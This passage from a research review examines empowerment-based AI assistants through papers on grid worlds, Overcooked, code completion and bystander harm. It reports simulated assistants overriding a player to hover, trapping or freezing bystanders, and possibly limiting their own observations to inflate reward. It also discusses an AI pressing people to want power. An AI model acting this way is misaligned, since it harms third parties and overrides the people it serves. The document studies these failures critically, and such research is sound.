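| At any of the seven positions, as the user chooses | 4 | 2.81 |
| At −3 or 3, as the user chooses | 9 | 1 |
| At −3 or 3, depending on the wind | 9 | 0 |

The stand-in ranks the first case lowest, although the user has the most control there, and it doesn't distinguish the user's choice from the wind. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes noise is weak and the same everywhere. In the grid test, the assistant using the stand-in still freed the person in at least 99% of runs, but the person took an average of 8.79 steps from the corner and 6.71 from the center.

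In the game, a copilot received the player's commands and replaced one only if it rated another action better by more than a set margin. The copilot couldn't see the flags, but its task reward in training depended on landing between them. The experiment therefore tests empowerment only as an addition to a goal-based reward.

They began with simulated pilots, each with a different flaw. The figures are percentages of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind.

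| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it. They agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their own control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

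Some participants commented that the better copilot steadied the lander but left them with less sideways control. The bonus could allow this because the user and the copilot steer the same lander. The spread of positions the lander can reach depends on what the two could do together, and it doesn't measure how much of that the user decides.

When the empowerment weight c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing gives up most of the positions that a hovering craft can still reach. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and settled on 0.001.

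### Counting the states another agent can reach

AvE needs a simulator to try out possible futures. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn by watching instead. They expected that a helper could serve most goals by preserving someone else's options. They based this on the theorems on power-seeking, which safety researchers usually cite as a reason to worry about what machines will do.

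They call the agent being helped the leader and define its choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader could find itself after n steps under its own policy.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, H(S′ | s), which also takes account of how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, H(A | s). It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads with certainty to a different state.

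A helper can estimate the first two by recording how often the leader moves from one state to another, without knowing which actions the leader has available. But doing so ignores whether the leader's actions caused the moves. Entropic choice and effective empowerment differ by exactly this amount:

effective empowerment = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

When outcomes are certain, the last term is zero and entropic choice equals effective empowerment. The next table applies the measures to a leader with four possible moves, looking one step ahead.

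| Situation | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of four open moves at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always walks north, though all four moves are open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random, but ice carries it to a random cell | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is boxed in and picks at random | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Entropic choice counts a leader's uncontrolled sliding on ice as freedom. A helper could therefore raise the measure by shoving the leader about at random. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's choice with the helper's own actions held fixed, so the helper gets no reward for variety it produces itself. Variety caused by a third agent's shoves or by the ice still counts.

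Immediate choice is the same quantity as the behavioral entropy H(B | s), so it is higher for the boxed-in leader than for the free one that always walks north. A helper rewarded for immediate choice gets more reward when it keeps the leader undecided, whether the leader has several good options or none.

In the first test, a helper could stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader, and it did so when it had a long horizon and put enough weight on later rewards. In the second test, the door was always open and the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow passage. With the same weight on later rewards but a short horizon, the helper blocked the entrance because the leader would have few moves available in a dead end. With a long horizon, it stayed out of the way. The AvE method opened the door only at horizons of two to five steps and kept clear of the passage only at one or two,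 so of the twelve horizons tried, it passed both tests only at two steps.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in two larger games. In a foraging game, the leader could collect an apple only when two agents stood on different sides of it at the same time. A helper trained only on the leader's choice was about as useful as one trained on the leader's reward. In a chase game, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers shared its reward. The researchers suspect that the helpers learned faster because the choice reward changed at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

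In both games, the researchers calculated the leader's choice from its actual policy, so these results don't show that a helper could have learned it by watching. A smaller, non-spatial test used recorded transitions instead. In it, a helper distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of them. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper distributed resources at random, about 8% when it was trained on their preferences, and between 7% and 8% when it maximized their choice.

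The only others present in the chase were the pursuers, who were adversaries. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier work on this kind of assistance left out people who are neither the user nor an enemy.

### Learning the effect of a user's actions

Myers, Ellis and colleagues brought the user's actions back into the measure. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), they trained an assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment, added up over time:

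E = expected sum over t of γᵗ · I(a_user ; s⁺ | s_t)

Here s⁺ is a state a random number of steps in the future, and a γ closer to 1 makes distant states more likely to be drawn. Because γᵗ also weights each step's term, the assistant has a reason to act now to give the user more influence later.

Estimating this directly would require the probability of every possible future. Myers and colleagues used contrastive learning instead, in which networks learn to tell the future that actually followed a situation from futures that followed other situations. Three networks each produce a list of numbers:

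- φ(s, a_assistant, a_user) describes the situation, including what the user just did.
- φ′(s, a_assistant) describes the same situation without the user's action.
- ψ(s⁺) describes a future state.

Training makes the product of φ and ψ large for futures that actually followed and small for the others, and does the same for φ′ and ψ. Once the networks have learned this, each product is the logarithm of how much more likely the future is in that situation than in general, up to a constant. Subtracting one from the other leaves the contribution of the user's action, which is the assistant's reward:

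r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(s⁺) ≈ log [ p(s⁺ | s, a_assistant, a_user) / p(s⁺ | s, a_assistant) ]

For example, suppose a user turns left or right equally often at a junction. Turning left leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and otherwise to the hall, while turning right does the reverse, so the user ends up in the kitchen half the time. When the user turns left and reaches the kitchen, the assistant receives log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. When the same turn leads to the hall, it loses 1.32 bits, so the average is 0.28 bits. If a block prevents the user from leaving the junction, the two probabilities in the ratio are equal and the reward is zero, so the assistant has a reason to remove the block.

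The ratio resembles the one in Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, but this assistant receives reward for the effects of the user's actions rather than its own actions.

The assistant alternates between improving the networks and improving its policy, learning by trial and error from new experience with the user. This requires it to see what the user does. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its reward without helping.

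### What the theorem guarantees

They also proved a link between this objective and what the user gets out of it:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

J is the reward the user can expect, averaged over possible goals and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number β measures how consistently the user picks better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.72. Turned around, the inequality gives a minimum for the user's reward, J ≥ (e/β)√E. With β = 10, an empowerment of 1 guarantees at least 0.27, and an empowerment of 4 guarantees 0.54. (E is in natural-logarithm units here, each worth about 1.44 bits.)

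The result depends on four assumptions:

- The user chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected return). Researchers call such a user Boltzmann-rational.
- Goals are uniformly distributed. The user's reward function is drawn at random in a way that favors no state over any other.
- Given enough time, the user can reach every state.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is sufficiently close to 1. The theorem doesn't specify how close.

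The proof starts with the distant future. Under the third assumption, which rules out permanent losses, the user's current state should no longer matter by then, so an action today is connected to the distant future only through the user's goal, which shapes both. The action therefore can't carry more information about that future than about the goal.

The second step limits how much a user's actions can reveal about their goal. A Boltzmann-rational user who has little to gain from any action behaves almost at random, so their actions reveal almost nothing. If the actions reveal a lot, the user must have been able to gain something by pursuing the goal.

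The assumption about goals is the most likely to fail. Suppose an assistant can open one of two corridors. The first leads to eight of a building's ten rooms and gives the user log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while the second leads to the other two rooms and gives 1 bit. If the user is equally likely to want any room, opening the first corridor succeeds 80% of the time. But if there is a 90% chance that the user wants one of the other two rooms, opening the first corridor succeeds only 10% of the time, and the assistant should open the second. Myers and colleagues say that the argument extends to other distributions of goals, but only with a correction for states that matter more often. Making that correction requires knowing something about what people want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise objects that empowerment leaves out whether people attain their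 goals.

A higher guaranteed minimum does not imply a higher reward. An assistant could double the guaranteed value from 0.27 to 0.54 while the user's actual average fell from 0.9 to 0.6, and the inequality would still hold. The guarantee also weakens as β grows. A very consistent user changes actions even for small gains, so actions that reveal a lot about the goal may not increase the user's reward very much.

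### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues tested harder versions of the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, as in the original benchmark, their method and AvE performed similarly in the end, though AvE learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, their method earned much more reward, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The experiments also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate recorded play played the role of the user. The assistant received an image of the kitchen and could move ingredients and dishes.

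| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the user's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant beat both earlier methods by a wide margin in the cramped room, so part of the new method's advantage over them comes from how badly they did. The new method beat the random assistant by 22 points in that room, but by only 2.4 in the ring-shaped kitchen, where every score was low.

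In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, although another pot was already nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a dish sooner, but adding to the user's pot gave the user's choice more effect on what happened next.

The assistant did far worse on the grid when it considered only the empowerment gained at the current step instead of planning ahead. None of these tests included real people.

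### Where a coding assistant should stop

Training by trial and error is impractical when the user is a person writing code. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models on existing programs, using a method called Empower (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). Like autocomplete, their assistant suggests a continuation, which the programmer accepts or rejects before writing more.

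Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong guess. A better assistant would write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. Ellis and colleagues look for such places in finished text:

1. They take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. A language model reads the code before the cut and estimates how likely each following token (a word or part of a word) was.
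3. They multiply these probabilities together, token by token, for as long as the product stays above a threshold.
4. They train the assistant to write exactly this stretch of the program and then stop.

In symbols, the length of the stretch is

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ p̂(next i tokens | code so far) < η

Suppose the next four tokens had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.6. The running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.56. With η = 0.32, the product must stay above 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The model that estimates the probabilities isn't given the problem the program is meant to solve, so its predictions tend to be uncertain wherever the next step depends on the programmer's purpose.

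Training the assistant requires no ratings of its suggestions and no practice with users. The training signal depends on the assumption that the programmer would have accepted whatever the original program contained.

### How closely the rule tracks empowerment

Ellis and colleagues derive the rule from the effective empowerment of someone writing the next token, x, when the later text is y:

I(x ; y | code so far) = H(x | code so far) − H(x | y, code so far) ≤ H(x | code so far)

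A predictable token has low entropy, so the programmer's empowerment over the later text must also be low. If the assistant writes that token, the programmer loses little influence and reaches the next real decision sooner.

A low upper limit shows that a stretch of code gives its writer little influence, but a high one doesn't show that the writer's choices matter. A variable's name, such as "total" or "result", may be as hard to predict as the choice of algorithm, and the rule stops for both. The upper limit is exact when the later text includes the token itself, as a finished program does, but only because every unpredictable token then counts as influence on the program.

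The estimate is also rough, because it uses the language model's probabilities in place of the programmer's and a single observed token in place of the entropy. For example, if a programmer writes one of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if the common token appears in the text and 3.32 bits if the rare one does.

More importantly, the rule accounts only for the current step. Ellis and colleagues describe their objective as that of Myers and colleagues with γ = 0. The theorem linking empowerment to reward requires γ close to 1, so it provides no guarantee for Empower. Training also doesn't measure whether a suggestion increases the programmer's influence. Empower is best understood as a rule, motivated by empowerment, for leaving unpredictable choices to the user.

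### A simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on 4,138 competition problems, each with one attempted solution. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the solutions, although the method is meant to learn from human writing. The researchers kept the incorrect solutions.

The same model then acted as the programmer on 554 new problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, it could accept or reject the assistant's suggestion and add up to ten tokens of its own. The researchers repeated the experiment, using Llama-3.3-70B both to generate the training programs and to act as the programmer. The main comparison was with SFT-20, an assistant trained on the same programs but always to write the next 20 tokens. Other assistants had been trained to write ten tokens or had received no special training.

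| Programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with SFT-20 | Solved with the best alternative | Gain over SFT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 151% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 107% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% | 191% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% | 31% |
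| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% | 72% |

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reported in its 2025 abstract that Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. In the detailed results, the gains over SFT-20 average 117% with one programmer and 98% with the other, and only one of the six pairings comes close to 192%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

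Empower still had the highest success rate in every pairing. Its relative lead over the best alternative ranged from 10% to 151%, and the smallest lead, 21.8% against 19.8%, is within the margin of error. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, even untrained assistants beat SFT-20, so SFT-20 was a weak baseline there. The researchers didn't test a programmer working alone, so the results don't show how much any of the assistants helped.

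Acceptance turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 59% of the suggestions from an untrained Qwen3-8B limited to ten tokens, and 49% of those from the Empower version, but solved more problems with the latter. Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that gives a correct program less credit the more the programmer had to read and write:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

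A correct program that required reading 400 tokens and writing 200 scores 0.87, and an incorrect one scores zero. Empower scored highest in all six pairings.

### A study with 18 people

Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to solve one of two Python problems. Each participant worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers had picked this pair because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

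| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

All the differences the researchers tested were statistically significant except the one in relevance. People accepted a higher share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with about 21 from the untrained model, because Empower made far fewer suggestions. The results cover what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved the problem more often or faster.

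The assistant in this study was also much less cautious than the one in the simulation. Its threshold of η = 4 let it continue until the tokens' combined probability fell to 1 in 16. If every token has a probability of 90%, this threshold allows 26 tokens, while the simulation's allows two.

People may have liked Empower because it stopped at decisions, or because it interrupted and wrote less. The study doesn't show which, since the two assistants differed in both respects. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, Ellis and colleagues had also tested assistants trained to stop after a random number of tokens, from one to 30. The programmer solved 11% to 16% of the problems with these assistants and 22% to 28% with Empower, which suggests that the choice of stopping point matters. The researchers didn't test the random version with people.

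## What happens to bystanders when an assistant empowers one user

An assistant often works around people who are neither its user nor the user's adversaries, and an action that gives the user more options can leave these bystanders with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) raised this problem in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* for caregiving, where a patient's assistant may share its surroundings with caregivers and relatives.

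The full paper, with Claire Jie Zhang as a fourth author, appeared in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a theorem and an experiment on a much wider range of layouts. In one of its examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work, even if the assistant has no information about the team.

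### Measuring the bystander's loss

The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal, earn 1 point for reaching it and then get a new goal in a random open cell. Their rewards are independent, so one can do well without the other doing worse. Walls and boxes can block their way. The assistant can't see either person's goal. In some versions it has a body that takes up a cell, and it can move only the boxes next to it. In others it has no body and can move any box.

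The assistant learns to maximize the user's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting for less. The researchers calculate the same total for the bystander, but the assistant receives no reward for it:

J_B(π_A) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · I(bystander's next H actions ; state after H steps | s_t)

Disempowerment is the fall in this total when the trained assistant, π_A, takes the place of a reference assistant, π_ref:

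D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

If D_B is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander relative to a reference assistant that chooses uniformly at random among its possible actions, in the same grid and with the same two people. Suppose the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment at each of three steps with the random assistant, and 2, 1 and 0 bits with the trained one. Without discounting, D_B is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

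Older measures of an AI's side effects, such as relative reachability, are based on which states remain accessible, so they can fail to detect a loss of control. For example, if a bystander used to choose among four floors in an elevator and the assistant now presses the buttons, all four floors are still accessible, but the bystander's empowerment over the next floor has fallen from 2 bits to zero.

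### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns "tradeoff" actions. Compared with the reference, such an action raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference would, added up over the states it visits. Let ε_out be a limit on how much the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. The theorem then states:

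if η · δ_B > ε_out, then D_B > 0

For example, with η = 3 and δ_B = 0.5, the tradeoff actions reduce the bystander's empowerment by 1.5 bits. If the bystander gains at most 1 bit elsewhere, its empowerment falls overall.

The theorem proves little beyond its assumptions. The proof subtracts the permitted gains from the bystander's total losses and shows that a net loss remains. It never uses the user's gain, so the same argument would apply to an assistant that obstructed the bystander without helping anyone. The theorem also doesn't show that maximizing a user's empowerment leads an assistant to choose tradeoff actions, which is the main thing one would want to know.

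Adding the losses from successive steps can count the same bits several times, because each loss already includes all later consequences of the action. Suppose the bystander has 1 bit whenever a door is open and none when it is shut. The reference always opens the door, the trained assistant always shuts it to the user's benefit, and γ is 0.9. If the door starts open, the bystander's total is 10 bits with the reference and 1 bit with the trained assistant, a loss of 9 bits. But the long-run loss is 9 bits at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 10, so η · δ_B is 90 bits.

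The theorem is therefore reliable only if ε_out also covers such double counting, but the assumption then already contains most of the conclusion. Experiments are needed to determine whether assistants actually disempower bystanders, and how often.

### Four hand-made grids

In the first version of the paper, the researchers trained the user and the bystander by reinforcement learning alongside a random assistant, then fixed their policies. They then trained assistants on four objectives that rewarded the user's empowerment or choice and did not require inferring a goal. They designed the layouts by hand, with a hallway that only one agent could pass through at a time and a user trapped in a corner.

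| What the assistant could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Push and pull neighboring boxes | It pushed a box to the right, which shut the bystander in the hallway, and never pulled the box back |
| Only push neighboring boxes | It helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without having a body | It disempowered the bystander even though it could not stand in anyone's way |
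| The same, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more and more often as training went on |

The bystander's loss was statistically significant in all four grids and under all four objectives.

In the first grid, the user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone, so the bystander's loss did not benefit the user. When a harmful action and a harmless one help the user equally, an assistant whose objective contains only the user's empowerment has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

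The second grid is evidence that a weaker assistant is not always safer. Without the ability to pull, the assistant could do less for the user and could no longer undo some of its own mistakes.

Freezing is different because it can directly benefit the user. Suppose the user either steps into a doorway or stays put, with equal probability. The bystander steps into the same doorway half the time, and when it does, the user's attempt fails. Measured by the user's position, the user's effective empowerment is 0.31 bits. If the assistant freezes the bystander away from the doorway, the user's effective empowerment rises to 1 bit. The bystander had 1 bit from choosing whether to step in, and now has none. This assistant freezes the bystander to make the user's actions more effective, whereas a surprise minimizer might do so to make its own observations more predictable.

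### One hallway, 110 times

To check whether the result depended on particular goals, the researchers generated 110 variations of the grid where the assistant could push and pull boxes. The empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The bystander lost power even when the two people had different goals and so were not competing for the same place.

The rate is high because all 110 variations contain the hallway and a box that can block it. Only the positions of the goals and of a key changed, while the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions stayed the same. In the four exceptions, a goal in the hallway prevented the assistant from pushing the box into place.

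The counting rule can't explain the high rate. According to the appendix, a layout counted only if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and last five rounds of training. The revised experiment's rule is easier to meet in one respect, because it counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment relative to the random assistant, whether or not the user gains. The 106 cases are good evidence that an assistant will reliably block this hallway, but they are closer to one case repeated than to a sample of places where people might use an assistant.

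### 400 generated grids

The revision therefore used 400 generated 5-by-5 grids. The user and the bystander followed routes planned by A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The researchers compared four levels of assistant ability and two objectives, which were maximizing the user's empowerment and inferring the user's goal and trying to help with it.

Depending on its abilities, the empowerment-maximizing assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of the grids. Across both objectives, the eight rates ranged from 27% to 96%, and both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. Disempowerment therefore depends on more than the layout, and extra abilities don't always increase it. The researchers take this as a sign that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help its user with less harm to others.

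The bystanders lost control in four ways:

- **The assistant stood on the goal.** An assistant with a body can occupy the cell that the bystander is trying to reach. Because it can't see the bystander's goal, it has no way of knowing that this cell matters more than its neighbors.
- **Boxes formed a bottleneck.** The assistant moved boxes out of the user's way and left them where they narrowed or closed the bystander's route, much as in the hand-made hallway.
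- **A trapped bystander stayed trapped.** The assistant gets no reward for freeing someone who isn't its user. A random assistant will sometimes move the right box by accident, so leaving the bystander alone can count as disempowerment.
- **The assistant froze the bystander.** This took away the bystander's control directly, without any change to the layout.

An assistant that walls someone in can have the same D_B as one that merely fails to let them out. Telling the two apart also requires comparing each with an assistant that does nothing.

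### Freezing the bystander: 96% against 27%

Of the two assistants that could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring one disempowered the bystander in 96% of grids and the empowerment-maximizing one in 27%. This is the sharpest contrast in the experiment, and it is surprising because in the first version, assistants that maximized the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander more and more.

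The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how each objective handles the bystander's movement. A goal-inferring assistant may treat the movement as noise, which freezing the bystander would remove. An empowerment-maximizing assistant may already expect the movement, so it would gain less by stopping it. The comparison of rates doesn't test this hypothesis. One test would be to vary only how predictable the bystander is. If the hypothesis is right, the goal-inferring assistant should freeze a bystander that walks back and forth on a fixed route less often than one that wanders.

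A change in the formula may also have mattered. The first version measured a person's empowerment by that person's own later position, while the revised version uses the state of the whole grid. In the doorway example, that state includes where the bystander went, which makes it easier to tell whether the user tried to step in. This raises the user's effective empowerment before the bystander is frozen from 0.31 to 0.5 bits, so freezing the bystander adds less.

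The 27% figure may also be low because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random. Such an assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too, so the bystander has already lost some control in the baseline. For example, if the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment when free and none when frozen, and the random assistant keeps it frozen a quarter of the time, its baseline empowerment averages 1.5 bits.

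| Share of time frozen | Bystander's average empowerment (bits) | Change from the random assistant | Change from an idle assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

An assistant that freezes the bystander a tenth of the time appears to empower it, although the bystander would have had more control if the assistant had done nothing. The 27% rate may therefore understate how often the empowerment-maximizing assistant took control away from the bystander.

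By the same reasoning, the 96% figure is stronger evidence against the goal-inferring assistant. In nearly every grid, that assistant left the bystander with less control than an assistant that froze the bystander at random. This result comes from one goal-inferring design with one unusual power, so it does not show that inferring goals is generally worse for bystanders. But the bystander's problem clearly isn't limited to empowerment. Any assistant with a single user may treat other people as obstacles, even one that tries to work out what its user wants.

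### Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. In the first version of the paper, the researchers trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which they called joint empowerment. (Van der Heiden and colleagues used the term for the empowerment of a whole team treated as one agent.) In the doorway example, freezing the bystander raises the user's empowerment from 0.31 to 1 bit but lowers the sum from 1.31 to 1, so this assistant would not freeze the bystander.

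They tested the sum in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander generally kept more empowerment than when the assistant served only the user, although they had expected the sum to fail. According to the main text, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the layouts and showed no significant change in the other 48%.

The appendix reverses these shares, with the bystander's empowerment rising in 51 of the 106 layouts (48%) and still falling in 55. Both changes were small. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended 2.08% above the level with a random assistant. Where it fell, it ended 0.59% below, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Joint empowerment therefore removed most of the harm in this hallway but gave the bystander little further benefit.

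Across the 106 layouts, the bystander earned significantly more reward than with the assistant that served only the user, but the user earned significantly less. In the original layout, both people still had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that multi-agent extensions of empowerment could help one person without harming another. The larger test supports the claim about avoiding harm better than the claim about helping, since the user still got help, but less of it.

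How much the user's lost reward counts against joint empowerment depends on what the user was entitled to. If the assistant had helped the user by blocking the hallway, some of that reward was a benefit taken from the bystander. But in the original grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much without moving the box, so a better objective or better training might avoid some of the loss.

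A sum doesn't guarantee the bystander anything, either. If an action gives the user 2 bits and takes 1 from the bystander, the sum rises by 1 and the assistant takes the action. The designer can give the bystander's empowerment a weight λ:

J_U + λ · J_B

The assistant then accepts a loss to the bystander only if the user's gain is more than λ times as large. With λ = 3, it would reject the action. With a large λ, however, the assistant mainly serves the bystander. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* instead combines people's power so that those with less power get more protection.

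Any such objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which the researchers say may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. A household robot might learn a family's habits, but a delivery robot on a busy pavement would have to estimate the options of strangers it sees for a few seconds.

### What the rates depend on

The generated grids are still far from a random sample of shared spaces. The generator traps the user and keeps the bystander's path clear, so the user has much to gain and the bystander much to lose. In a building where both start with open routes, an assistant might have less reason to move anything. If the bystander is trapped too, moving boxes could free both people.

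Any positive D_B counts, from a loss of a hundredth of a bit to complete confinement, so the rates measure only how often bystanders lost empowerment. The researchers estimate empowerment by sampling possible futures, so some small differences will be estimation errors. If an assistant had no real effect on the bystander, these errors alone could produce an apparent fall in up to half of the grids. The empowerment-maximizing assistant's rates of 27% to 56% are therefore weaker evidence of harm than the goal-inferring assistant's 96%.

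The experiment measures empowerment over three steps. If the assistant closes a passage five steps away from the bystander, the measure doesn't register the loss until the bystander comes closer, and never does if the episode ends first. A longer horizon could reveal more disempowerment of this kind, but it could also reveal less, because a bystander that can walk around a box in five steps has lost little over a longer period.

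Empowerment also depends on position, because a corner blocks two of a person's moves. An assistant that helps a bystander reach goals in the corners could therefore raise the bystander's reward while lowering their empowerment.

A bystander who always takes the same shortest route has no effective empowerment to lose, even if the assistant blocks every other route. The first version of the paper avoided this problem by measuring both people's empowerment as if they moved uniformly at random. The resulting measure reflects the options open to the bystander, including many they would never use.

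No real people took part, and the simulated ones did not adapt to the assistant. A person who was repeatedly blocked might move the box, complain to the user, take another route or switch the assistant off. Some of these responses would reduce the harm. But a bystander who learned to stay away from the assistant would lose the use of part of the room, and an experiment with fixed policies can't detect that.

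No other team appears to have published a replication. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cited the range of 27% to 56% in November 2026 but did not rerun the experiment. The original researchers released the code for the first version, and training the people and the assistants on all of its objectives in one layout takes less than five minutes on a single graphics card. Another team would need little compute to repeat the comparison with an idle reference or a longer horizon.

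## When more empowerment is not more help, and measures based on goals

An assistant that maximizes a user's empowerment doesn't have to guess the user's goal, but it can't tell useful options from useless ones or recognize when the user would rather give some up.

### Cannell's argument for empowerment alone

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that a safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values" because it can simply empower us. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence and usually treat it as a danger, since it gives a machine with almost any goal a reason to seek power. Cannell applied the same reasoning to humans, concluding that an AI that gives us power will help us reach our goals,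 whatever they are.

He lists four statements and holds that at least one must be true:

1. In realistic environments, different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful for artificial general intelligence (AGI).
3. An AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximizes.

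Cannell rejects the first three statements. He considers convergence obvious and well supported, and adds that it would be good news in another way if it failed. He rejects the second because, if empowerment does help with most goals, an approximation of it should help an AGI plan. He finds the third implausible because a capable planner has to predict both itself and the people around it. That leaves the fourth. A system that can estimate its own empowerment in a predicted future could run the same estimate for someone else, so Cannell expects most technical obstacles to an altruistic AGI to be obstacles to a selfish one too.

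One commenter objected that all four statements could be false. For example, empowering someone else may require solving problems that a selfish agent doesn't face, such as deciding who counts as a person. Even if the fourth statement is true, it shows only that the two designs are similar, not that people would like the result.

For that, Cannell relies on a stronger form of convergence, described in the comments. He expects plans that maximize power to become the same as plans that maximize what the person values as the discount factor β approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The theorems on power-seeking don't establish this, because a tendency that holds for many rewards may not hold for a particular person's reward.

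Agreement between the two plans may not be reassuring, because they can agree when neither ever spends anything. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year, and a person values all spending equally except that each year of waiting multiplies its value by β. With β = 0.94, a year's wait multiplies the money's value by 0.94 × 1.05 = 0.99, so the person should spend it now. With β = 0.97, the factor is 1.02 every year, so it is always better to wait another year, and the person never spends the money, just like the empowerment maximizer.

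### Giving up options on purpose

Charlie Steiner made a similar point in the comments. An AI that only wants someone to be powerful has a reason to oppose whatever they would spend their power on. It would do better to persuade them to want power for its own sake, or to rewrite them so that they do. Steiner compared this to rivers that all flow into the same ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source.

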